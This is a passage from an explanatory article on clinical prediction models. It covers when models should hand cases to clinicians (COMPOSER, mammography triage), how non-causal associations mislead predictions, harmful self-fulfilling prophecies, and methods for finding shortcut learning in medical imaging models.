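Patient A's case is hard for everyone, so a referral would take a clinician's time and make an error slightly more likely. The model can't examine Patient B, but her diagnosis might be obvious to anyone who did.

Handing over works best when models and clinicians make different mistakes. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* described an earlier mammography study in which the model alone found 84.6% of cancers and correctly cleared 91.3% of healthy women. The average radiologist achieved 87.2% and 93.4%. When the model dismissed the clearest normal cases and assisted a radiologist with the rest, the figures rose to 89.8% and 94.4%, although some of the gain may have come from the assistance rather than the handover.

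Learning to defer requires records of what clinicians decided without the model's help in many cases with known outcomes, and few hospitals have these. Estimates of clinicians' accuracy also go out of date as staff change. A model trained on the decisions of senior specialists may hand too many cases to a junior doctor on a night shift.

### COMPOSER and the "indeterminate" label

The sepsis model COMPOSER abstains because a patient is unfamiliar, whatever the predicted risk. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, designed it to predict sepsis 4 to 48 hours before doctors suspect it. They trained and tested it on 515,720 patients in intensive care units and emergency departments at two American hospital systems. Every hour, it does the following for each patient:

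1. It gives less weight to older vital signs and lab results, then compresses the record into a short list of numbers.
2. It compares this list with two stored collections of training examples, one septic and one non-septic. The developers chose these examples by how much data was missing and how well the model predicted them.
3. For each collection, it calculates the share of stored examples that are at least as unusual as the new patient. An example is unusual if its numbers have little similarity to the others'.
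4. If the share is 5% or less for both collections, it returns "indeterminate". Otherwise it calculates the risk of sepsis.

Suppose COMPOSER compares a new patient with 1,000 septic and 1,000 non-septic examples. If 30 septic and 20 non-septic examples are at least as unusual as the patient, the shares are 3% and 2%, and COMPOSER labels the patient indeterminate. If the septic count were 80, the share would be 8% and the patient would get a prediction. COMPOSER uses this ranking, which comes from conformal prediction, to check whether a patient is familiar, so a familiar patient with a 50% risk still gets a prediction.

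COMPOSER labelled about 20% of non-septic hourly windows and 8% of septic ones indeterminate, across more than 6 million windows in total. Few patients with sepsis had all their septic windows labelled indeterminate; the median across the six patient groups was 1.1%.

Shashikumar and colleagues report that COMPOSER raised 77% to 85% fewer false alarms than baseline models, and they attribute the reduction to the label. In intensive care at the hospital that supplied no training data, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is just under one false alarm an hour instead of about six.

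The label probably doesn't account for the whole fall in false alarms. The ordinary network also lacked the special treatment of old measurements, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. The share of alarms that were correct was nearly the same, at 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the network. That is hard to reconcile with such a large fall in false alarms, unless correct alarms also fell or the two measures count alarms differently. In intensive care, COMPOSER had 78% fewer false alarms than a commercial model from the records company Epic. In the emergency department, the two had similar rates (0.047 and 0.05 per patient-hour), though COMPOSER's alarms came earlier.

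Shashikumar and colleagues wrote that it was not obvious how clinicians should treat an indeterminate case differently from one with a low risk score. One of their suggestions was to sort indeterminate cases by risk score and by how much data was missing, so that the label could prompt a specific action, such as ordering more lab tests.

### Did patients do better with COMPOSER?

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied 6,217 patients with sepsis in two San Diego emergency departments. Of these, 5,065 were seen before the departments began using the model, COMPOSER, and 1,152 in the five months afterwards. COMPOSER sent its alerts to nurses, who responded to about 55% of them by choosing "Will Notify MD Immediately".

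In the later period, 9.5% of the patients died in hospital. A statistical model based on earlier trends had predicted 11.4%, so mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5). Staff also completed the recommended set of sepsis treatments for 53.4% of patients, compared with an expected 48.4%.

More than half of the mortality benefit depends on the prediction that mortality would have risen without COMPOSER. Mortality actually fell by only 0.8 percentage points, from 10.3%, and the reduction was significant at only one of the two sites. Boussina and colleagues had no other sepsis initiative under way, but they had no department without COMPOSER to compare over the same months, so they cannot rule out that something else changed.

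Even a perfect estimate of COMPOSER's overall effect would not show whether the indeterminate label helped, because no patients got COMPOSER without the label. Patients in the later period got the whole system, including the early prediction, the alert and the nurse's judgement. The label may have helped by keeping alerts rare enough for nurses to take them seriously, since each nurse received an average of 1.65 a month. A hospital could test this by randomly assigning patients to versions with and without the label. The study also left out patients who turned out not to have sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

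A later version, described in the post *COMPOSER-LLM*, gathers more information when its first prediction is highly uncertain. A language model reads the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it, such as bleeding in the gut. In a silent trial in emergency departments, the system detected about 70% of sepsis cases, and about 58% of its alarms were correct. Clinicians reviewed the false alarms and found that about 62% of those patients had a suspected or confirmed bacterial infection.

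The developers reported these figures themselves, and a silent trial cannot show whether patients do better. Still, reading the notes makes sense when a risk score is uncertain, because it adds information before anyone interrupts a nurse. But an unfamiliar patient with missing lab results may need the tests as well.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Some European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. In hybrid reading, the AI model's decision stands when its uncertainty is low, and radiologists read the rest. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a Dutch test of this strategy by Verboom and colleagues on 41,469 past examinations. They used half to set the thresholds and half to test the strategy. The model estimated the probability of cancer for each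 examination, and its decision stood if the entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, was low.

| | Two radiologists | Hybrid reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled for more tests, per 1,000 | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers detected, per 1,000 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 100% | 61.9% |

The uncertainty score identified the harder cases, as the model's AUC was 0.96 for certain predictions and 0.87 for uncertain ones. But the model alone would have made 19% of the decisions to recall a woman, and most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. Verboom suggests radiologists could also review those recalls. She also wants a prospective trial to measure how much reading time the strategy saves, which matters because the mammograms left for radiologists may take longer to read.

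The strongest evidence supports a more cautious division of labour. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. One radiologist read the examinations that the AI rated low or intermediate risk, and two read the high-risk ones, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that, in the trial's earlier results, AI-supported screening reduced screen-reading by 44% and detected 29% more cancers, without more false positives.

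The final results concerned interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds and include cancers that screening missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. A radiologist read every mammogram, so MASAI does not show that AI can safely decide alone.

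*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a bolder proposal from a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations. If only the scans that the AI rated high-risk went to a radiologist, human reading would fall by about 70%, but the programme would miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. This would save far more work than the Dutch strategy but miss more cancers. Both studies were retrospective, so neither shows how radiologists would perform on the cases left to them.

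### Which patients get handed over?

A model may abstain much more often for some groups than for others. In the Dutch study, younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result. They lose little, because two radiologists then read their mammograms, as would happen without AI. Abstention in COMPOSER is more worrying because a patient labelled indeterminate gets no risk score. Missing measurements are one reason for that label, so patients who receive fewer tests could also receive fewer warnings.

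Abstention can make the remaining answers more accurate overall but less accurate for one group. Suppose a model is right about 70 of 100 patients in a group. It is confident about 60 of the 100, but right about only 35 of those. If it answers only for those 60, its accuracy in the group falls from 70% to 58%. This can happen when a model relies on a shortcut that produces confident but wrong predictions in that group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 that abstention often widened gaps in accuracy between groups, on tasks that included chest X-rays. A developer should therefore draw a separate risk–coverage curve for each group.

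Another objection is that clinicians may also struggle with the cases a model hands over. The benefit of handing them over therefore depends on clinicians' error rate on those cases, not on all patients. In the invented test above, the model answers 600 patients and refers 400, about whom it would have made 98 errors. If clinicians are wrong about 8% of all patients, a hospital might expect them to make 32 errors on these 400, preventing 66. But if they are wrong about 20% of these harder patients, they will make 80 errors and prevent only 18.

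A case that is hard for the model may be easier for a clinician, who can examine the patient, ask questions or order a missing test. A radiologist who sees only the same image as the model has less of an advantage. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* compared several ways of deciding uncertain mammograms. The radiologists' AUC was 0.830 without AI and 0.884 when the final decision in uncertain cases combined their judgement with the AI's. The comparison with unaided reading cannot isolate the effect of combining judgements in uncertain cases, but it gives some support to Kompa and colleagues' preference for leaving an uncertain model's output on the screen.

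## When does an association that is not causal mislead a clinical prediction?

Whether a non-causal association misleads depends on how it arose and on what people use it to decide. The pneumonia model that rated people with asthma as low-risk was correct for the patients in its data, so there was no reason for its uncertainty estimate to be high, and abstention would not have helped. The danger came from how hospitals would have used the prediction.

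### Treatment that changes the outcome

asthma → intensive care → lower risk of death

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions tested whether machine learning could estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a system that learned readable rules produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

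*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract, reports that the project's doctors thought the rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death from pneumonia probably reflected a true pattern. Hospitals considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so they usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment there worked so well that these patients died less often than others with pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

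Suppose patients with asthma have a 20% risk of death at home and a 5% risk in intensive care, while everyone else has an 11% risk. If all the patients with asthma went to intensive care, the records reflect only the 5% risk. A hospital that used a model trained on those records to decide whom to send home would start with the patients with asthma, raising their risk from 5% to 20%.

The project team decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They assumed the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, but knew ways to fix it, such as deleting the asthma variable. They worried more that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment and so look low-risk. The team instead chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but stores the effect of asthma as a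 single visible weight that a person can change.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model, in which each input's effect can be graphed separately, to 14,199 of the project's patients. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 for logistic regression. The graphs showed the asthma pattern and two others that the project's researchers had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. The explanation for asthma also rests on the doctors' judgement, because testing it by withholding intensive care would be unethical.

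### A common cause

pneumonia rate ← hospital → appearance of the X-ray

In the 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, the hospital affected both how common pneumonia was and what the X-rays looked like. Technicians placed a metal token in the corner of each image, and the tokens differed between hospitals. Hiding the tokens would not have stopped a network from identifying the hospital. In a sample of NIH X-rays, about 73% of image regions were each enough for a network to do so with at least 95% certainty.

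The difference in pneumonia rates had at least two likely sources. Most of the Mount Sinai films came from portable scanners, which staff used for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. The software that labelled those films also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. So the model could gain accuracy by learning one hospital's labelling practices, which are unrelated to the state of a patient's lungs.

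When Zech and colleagues divided the pneumonia cases in the training data equally between the two hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new films from those hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When they made pneumonia 99 times as common at Mount Sinai as at the other hospital, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new films from the same hospitals but fell to 0.641 on the Indiana films. The COVID-19 models that failed on X-rays from new sources may have had the same problem.

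A model trained at a single hospital can still learn an association that is not causal. One network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient portable X-rays from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy on 6,254 test films. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency films with their colours inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked at the images. Pneumonia was also more common on the inpatient wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

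The department was easy to recognize, as that 100% shows, but it would be nearly worthless as a shortcut. About 93% of the portable films came from the wards, so a rule that ranked patients by department alone would have an AUC of about 0.51, barely better than chance. Ranking by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) likewise found that how much models relied on shortcuts depended on how strong the correlation was in the training data. The danger would be greater in a hospital that used one scanner for intensive care and another for outpatients.

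### Selection into the data

long journey → patient arrives alive ← mild injury

The way patients enter a dataset can also create an association. *Association of Time to Definitive Hemostasis With Mortality*, a study of people with injured internal organs, warns that patients who take longer to reach hospital may survive more often because the most severely injured die before arriving.

Suppose 100 people with mild injuries and 100 with severe injuries live near a hospital, and the same numbers live far away. In hospital, 2% of the mildly injured and 40% of the severely injured die. Everyone nearby arrives alive, and 42 of the 200 die there, or 21%. Half of the severely injured people from far away die on the journey. Of the 150 who arrive, 22 die, or 15%. In the hospital's records, a long journey would be associated with better survival, although 72 of the 200 people from far away died,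 compared with 42 of the 200 from nearby.

Researchers can introduce a similar bias by including only patients with enough data in their records, as many studies do. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients whom anaesthetists had graded severely ill had lab results on about five times as many days as those graded healthy. Requiring a minimum number of lab results would therefore skew the training data towards sicker patients, and the model might be unreliable for healthier ones.

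### Tests that reveal what clinicians suspect

death ← illness → doctor's suspicion → blood test at 4 am

Illness is again a common cause, since it leads to both the test and the death. But here a clinician decides whether to order the test, so the model's prediction may repeat what the clinician already thinks.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used 272 types of lab test from 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to predict who would be alive three years later. For 118 of the 174 tests whose timing and results they compared, the timing (the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test) predicted survival better than the result did.

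Of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors rarely order this test in the middle of the night unless they are worried about a patient, so the hour reflects their concern. Agniel and colleagues found that whether the patient was in hospital or at a clinic explained only part of the pattern. Their models used one type of test at a time, along with age, sex and race, so a model that combined many results might depend less on timing.

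The effects of staff testing habits can be mistaken for biology. Researchers first attributed a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients to the body clock. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* reports that later work traced at least part of the rhythm to staff testing sicker patients more often.

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of an early version of the sepsis model sold by Epic. The AUC was 0.62 for all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the evaluators excluded predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment. An updated version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 before sepsis criteria were met, and between 0.80 and 0.90 when evaluators counted only predictions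 made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

Yang and colleagues point out that an earlier cut-off also changes which patients and predictions remain, so the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 does not measure exactly how much the early model relied on clinicians' suspicions. They also distinguish this reliance from data leakage, in which a model gets information from the future, such as a discharge code. A 4 am test order is already on the record when the model makes its prediction, so a check for leakage would not flag it.

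### Three uses of a prediction

The least demanding use of a model is to rank current patients in the hospital that supplied the data. A non-causal predictor is usually harmless for this use if nobody changes the patients' care because of the ranking. Caruana (2022) calls the unedited pneumonia model correct for actuarial use, such as by a health insurer. Under the usual care, people with asthma die less often from pneumonia, and an insurer estimating its costs only needs to know how often they die.

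For the model to remain reliable at another hospital, whatever produced the association must also work the same way there. Chemistry and anatomy are likely to be similar between hospitals, but testing schedules and scanner settings may differ.

Choosing a treatment is different, because the clinician needs to know what would happen to the same patient with and without it. The clinician cannot infer from the low risk of patients with asthma what would happen if they stayed at home. The estimated effect of the treatment has to be causal, but the model's inputs do not all have to be causes. A cough, for example, can help identify who would benefit from antibiotics.

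| Predictor | Ranking patients while care stays the same | Moving the model | Choosing what to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of asthma | Harmless | Misleads if the new hospital treats asthma less intensively | Dangerous, because the low risk depends on the treatment |
| Hospital's token on an X-ray | Useless for comparing patients within one hospital | Misleads | Misleads |
| Long journey to hospital | Harmless | Misleads if ambulance services differ | Dangerous if someone concludes that delay is safe |
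| Blood test at 4 am | Accurate, but adds little for the doctor who ordered it | Misleads if the new hospital tests everyone at 4 am | Falsely reassuring about patients whom nobody has thought to test |

The last cell is the main problem with an early-warning model that depends on clinicians' suspicions. The model gives a low score to a patient whose illness everyone has missed, when a warning would be most useful.

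### How an accurate prediction can cause harm

A prediction can do harm even if the model relies on a real feature of the disease. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then treats only the patients with the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital is therefore withholding radiotherapy from the patients it would have helped, and they die sooner, as the model predicted.

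With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Group | Model's predicted survival | Survival when everyone got radiotherapy | Survival when the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% | 60% (treated) |
| 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40% | 40% | 20% (untreated) |

Twenty more patients die within six months, but the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups are now easier to tell apart. Someone monitoring only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

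A helpful model can look worse because doctors act on its predictions. Suppose a model sorts patients into two equally large groups, and without treatment 40% of the high-risk group and 10% of the low-risk group would have heart attacks. If doctors treat the high-risk group and halve its rate to 20%, the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. A hospital might then withdraw the model even though it was helping doctors prevent heart attacks.

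Calibration changes in both examples because the predicted rates no longer match the observed ones. In their simplified setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to decide treatment, using it did not change anyone's outcome. Either treatment decisions stayed the same, or they changed only for patients on whom the treatment had no effect. Poor calibration after deployment can therefore be a sign of benefit, harm or an unrelated shift.

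Recalibrating on recent local patients, which is good advice for ordinary distribution shift, would hide the harm in the radiotherapy example. The model would predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. It would be perfectly calibrated again, and the hospital would keep withholding the treatment.

The evidence that this can happen is mathematical, and the proofs assume a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues use simulations to suggest that the harm does not require unusually large treatment effects, but they do not document a hospital where it occurred. The closest real practice they cite is in small-cell lung cancer, where prognostic scores are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from futile treatment. This is reasonable if the treatment is futile for them, but once no one with a poor score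 is treated, new records can't show whether it is.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly giving some clinicians access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. For treatment decisions, they prefer models that estimate the outcome under each option. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that alter what they predict, repeats their recommendation to test whether using a model improves patients' outcomes. A warning about spurious correlations would not replace this test, because the speed of a tumour's growth is not a spurious predictor.

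### Should developers remove every non-causal cue?

Removing every non-causal cue would throw away valid information. Agniel and colleagues argue that models can learn about a patient's health from the effects of hospital routines on patient records. A normal white cell count at 4 am is associated with a worse outlook, and a model that ignored the hour would underestimate that patient's risk. The study of injured organs makes a similar point about journey times. A hospital can reasonably expect patients who arrive late to be more stable, without concluding that the delay helped them.

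Removing such an association is also hard. If a developer deleted asthma from the pneumonia dataset's 46 inputs, the model could still learn some of the same pattern from others, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease. Changing the asthma weight by hand is more direct, but would probably make the model look less accurate, because the test patients with asthma also got intensive care. That lower measured accuracy is worth accepting in a model used to decide whom to admit, but not in an insurer's model.

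A developer should keep a non-causal cue if it will be available and mean the same thing when someone uses the prediction. The times of yesterday's blood tests could help a hospital estimate how many beds it will need tomorrow. They are a poor basis for deciding whether to test a patient for sepsis, because that decision determines whether there is a test to record. Good performance in other hospitals does not show that a cue meets these conditions. A chest drain may predict a collapsed lung in every hospital, but patients still waiting for the diagnosis do not have a drain.

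## How can a shortcut be found in a trained model?

A model trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays may instead be detecting chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. If someone has recorded which patients had a drain, a developer can check this by comparing the model's results for patients with and without one. Without those records, the developer can add a drain to an image or erase one and see whether the model's output changes. Shortcuts that nobody has thought of are the hardest to find.

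### Comparing groups where the cue and the disease disagree

A developer who has labels for both the disease and the cue can sort test patients into four groups: those with both, those with neither, those with only the disease, and those with only the cue. A model that relies on drains will do well on the first two groups and badly on the other two. Overall accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients are in the first two groups, and the model is right about 95% of them but only 20% of the other 100. Its overall accuracy is still 87.5%.

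In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on a model for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They chose the training X-rays so that effusion went with a particular sex and age group about 90% of the time. On new X-rays with the same pattern, accuracy was 82.6%. It fell to 64.0% when they removed the association and to 42.6% when they reversed it. A similar model that estimated age group from brain scans fell from 96.3% to 27.2% on reversed data. Both models did worse on reversed data than guessing, which would give about 50%. That is strong evidence of a shortcut, because a model that merely found the new patients harder would normally fall towards 50%, not below it.

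A smaller gap is harder to interpret because collapsed lungs that doctors have not yet treated may be smaller and harder for anyone to see, so a model could miss more of them even if it does not rely on drains. Labels for cues such as drains are also scarce. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) argues that hospitals keep records too inconsistently for developers to track every possible cue. It gives the example of ECG cables, which few hospitals would think to label but which models have used to predict atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

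### Shortcut testing

Brown and colleagues introduced shortcut testing in 2023 to check whether a shortcut is the reason a model performs differently in different groups. It suits characteristics such as age, which a network can encode without relying on it. The developer takes these steps:

1. Give the network two outputs, one for the disease and one for the patient's age, both calculated from the same internal numbers.
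2. Train many versions, rewarding some for encoding age and penalizing others for it, to varying degrees.
3. For each version, measure how well it encodes age, how well it detects the disease, and how much its performance differs between age groups.
4. Check whether the difference between age groups grows as the encoding gets stronger.

These invented results show two possible outcomes:

| AUC for recovering age group | Gap in detection rate between old and young, Model A | The same gap, Model B |
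|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 points | 9 points |
| 0.75 | 6 points | 9 points |
| 0.90 | 11 points | 9 points |

Model A probably uses age as a shortcut. Model B's gap has some other cause, such as less accurate labels for young patients, and removing age from the network would not help them.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) reports that Brown and colleagues found that clinical models often encoded age or sex, but that this did not always make their predictions unfair. Achara and colleagues' own results agree. They trained one network on 10,000 chest X-rays in which sex matched effusion 99.5% of the time, and another on 10,000 in which the two were unrelated. A simple classifier could recover sex from both networks almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.924 and 0.909, yet the second network was much more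 accurate in its worst group.

Shortcut testing requires the training data and many training runs, so a hospital could not apply it to a model it had bought. It can also mislead when age affects the disease itself. Forcing a network to discard age may also remove real signs of disease that change with age, and its performance would then fall even if it had never used a shortcut.

### Editing the cue: the COVID-19 study

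A developer who has no labels for a cue can edit the cue in an image, leave the rest of the image unchanged and run the model again. If the output changes much more than it does after other edits of the same size, the model relies on the cue for that image.

The best-known use of this method is *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020), a study of the COVID-19 models that failed on X-rays from new sources. DeGrave and colleagues noticed that many developers had taken all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly.

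DeGrave and colleagues copied this design. Their first dataset combined positive X-rays from a collection of 408, mostly taken from scientific papers and websites, with negative ones from the NIH's collection of 112,120. Their second dataset seemed safer because both parts came from the Valencia region of Spain and the same research team had published them. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. Networks trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on that data and badly on the first dataset, so using a single region had not solved the problem.

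DeGrave and colleagues then considered other explanations. Simpler networks had the same gap, so excessive complexity did not explain it. The definition of a positive case also differed. Papers tend to print X-rays with visible signs of COVID-19, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when they counted only the Spanish patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

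To find out what the networks relied on, DeGrave and colleagues made heatmaps, which color each pixel by how much it contributed to the prediction. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm, or the markers that technicians use to label left and right. They also trained pairs of image generators, one to make negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse. The generators changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but also changed the markers and the image edges.

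The edits provided the most direct evidence. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the model's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's odds more. In another test, moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tended to appear in the positive X-rays, multiplied the odds by about 700.

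These figures are for individual images, so they show that a marker can determine a prediction but not how much of the models' overall performance came from markers. Cutting and pasting can also produce an image unlike any real X-ray, which might itself affect the prediction. The random patches are a partial check on this because they disturb the image too. The method does not work for cues that cannot be cut out, such as the many small differences between men's and women's chests.

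### When the outside hospital shares the shortcut

A fall in performance at a new hospital can reveal a shortcut, but a good result there does not rule one out. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognize a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back. Both abilities carried over between their two datasets. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both datasets, a model that only recognized men would score above chance on both.

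Patient position was one shortcut that did carry over. It differed between positive and negative X-rays in a similar way in both datasets, and the shoulder experiment had shown that it could affect the output. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They did not measure how much of the performance that remained on the second dataset depended on shared cues, so the size of that minority is unknown.

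A test on outside data is therefore most informative when the suspected cue relates differently to the disease in that data than in the training data. For chest drains, that means testing on X-rays taken before treatment.

### Detective models and dataset audits

Contrast and sharpness vary between X-ray machines, and they affect the whole image, including the signs of disease. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, built networks that could recognize only one of these cues, which they called detectives:

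1. They took 46,894 normal chest X-rays and split them at random into two equal groups.
2. They changed the sharpness of one group and trained a network to tell the groups apart. None of the patients had a disease, so the network could learn only the difference in sharpness. They trained another network on contrast in the same way.
3. They tested each detective on COVID-19 X-rays collected in the same hospitals over the same months, where positive and negative films should not differ in sharpness or contrast. An AUC near 0.5 meant that the detective was not picking up the disease itself.
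4. They added the cue to the positive or negative films and checked that the detective could now separate them perfectly.

The detectives passed, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.56 on the first exam and perfect separation on the second. Zhang and colleagues then applied them to four other COVID-19 datasets:

| Dataset | AUC from sharpness | AUC from contrast |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx, an early public collection | 0.84 | 0.81 |
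| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Eleven Spanish hospitals | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC, from several institutions | 0.45 | 0.53 |

A network trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on COVIDx test films but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three datasets. A network trained on the dataset from the first exam had an AUC of 0.78 on that dataset and 0.75 to 0.79 on the others. Comparing each network only on its own dataset would have favored the COVIDx network, even though it generalized worse.

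The detectives analyze only the dataset, not the diagnostic model. They show that sharpness and contrast could have served as shortcuts in COVIDx, but the drop from 1.00 may also have come from markers or other cues. A detective detects only the cue it was trained on, and it can miss even that cue if the effects cancel out, for example if positive films are sharper in one hospital and blurrier in another.

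A developer can audit a dataset before training anything. The simplest audit ranks patients by one recorded field, such as hospital or scanner, and calculates the AUC of that ranking. This would have exposed the link between hospital and pneumonia in the Mount Sinai and NIH data. DeGrave and colleagues averaged all the images from each of their sources, and the averages showed the different markers. An audit of recorded fields cannot detect a cue that nobody recorded, and averaging blurs away anything that appears in a different place in each image.

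### Heatmaps and clusters

Heatmaps may miss cues that the developer does not already suspect, even though the developer does not have to name a cue to use them. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2022 by planting artificial cues in training images, so that they knew which models relied on them. Heatmaps and two other kinds of explanation were ineffective when the user did not know what to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps could also highlight a cue that the model did not rely on.

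A heatmap shows where a model is sensitive but not what it detects there. Heat over the lungs could come from pneumonia or from one scanner's contrast, so a heatmap confined to the lungs is weak evidence that the model is sound. DeGrave and colleagues wanted explanation methods to be a prerequisite for clinical use, but in their own study the heatmaps only suggested that the model relied on the markers, and they confirmed it by editing the images.

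Thousands of heatmaps are too many to inspect carefully, so some researchers use a computer to group similar ones and look for recurring patterns, such as heat in the same corner of many images. Others take the patients the model got wrong, cluster them by the network's internal activations and look for what each cluster has in common. If one cluster consists of patients with collapsed lungs but no chest drains, the developer can test whether the model relies on drains by editing the images.

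Clustering a model's errors can't reveal a shortcut that causes no errors in the test data. If every test patient with a collapsed lung has a drain and nobody else does, a model that detects only drains will be right every time. Clustering algorithms also usually return groups whether or not the groups are meaningful, and a cluster may just be a set of difficult cases.

### OSCAR

Achara and colleagues developed OSCAR to replace visual inspection of heatmaps with a statistical test. It requires labels for the suspected characteristic, such as sex, but not the location of the cue in the image. OSCAR compares three networks: the one being tested, one trained to recognize sex, and a reference network trained to detect the disease on data in which sex and disease are unrelated.

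1. Make a heatmap from each network for every test image.
2. Divide the images into the same squares, and rank the squares by how much heat they contain.
3. Take each square's median rank across all images, which gives one ranking per network.
4. From the rankings of the tested network and the sex network, subtract whatever the reference network's ranking can predict.
5. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of remainders.

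Suppose a square at the edge of the breast ranks 5th for the tested network, 3rd for the sex network and 60th for the reference network. The tested network and the sex network both give it far more weight than detecting the disease seems to require. Many squares like this would produce a correlation close to 1.

On chest X-rays where sex matched effusion 99.5% of the time, the correlation ranged from 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the network type and the size of the squares. It was 0.89 for a model that detected Alzheimer's disease on brain scans, again with sex as the cue. The best evidence for the method is that the correlation fell towards zero when Achara and colleagues made the shortcut less useful by gradually adding X-rays in which sex and effusion did not match.

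OSCAR inherits the faults of its heatmaps, and it works only if the same square covers roughly the same anatomy in every patient. Its p-values are probably too small, because the test shuffles the squares as if they were unrelated, when neighboring squares tend to have similar heat. The reference network may also have a shortcut of its own. OSCAR describes a whole dataset, so it cannot flag an individual patient.

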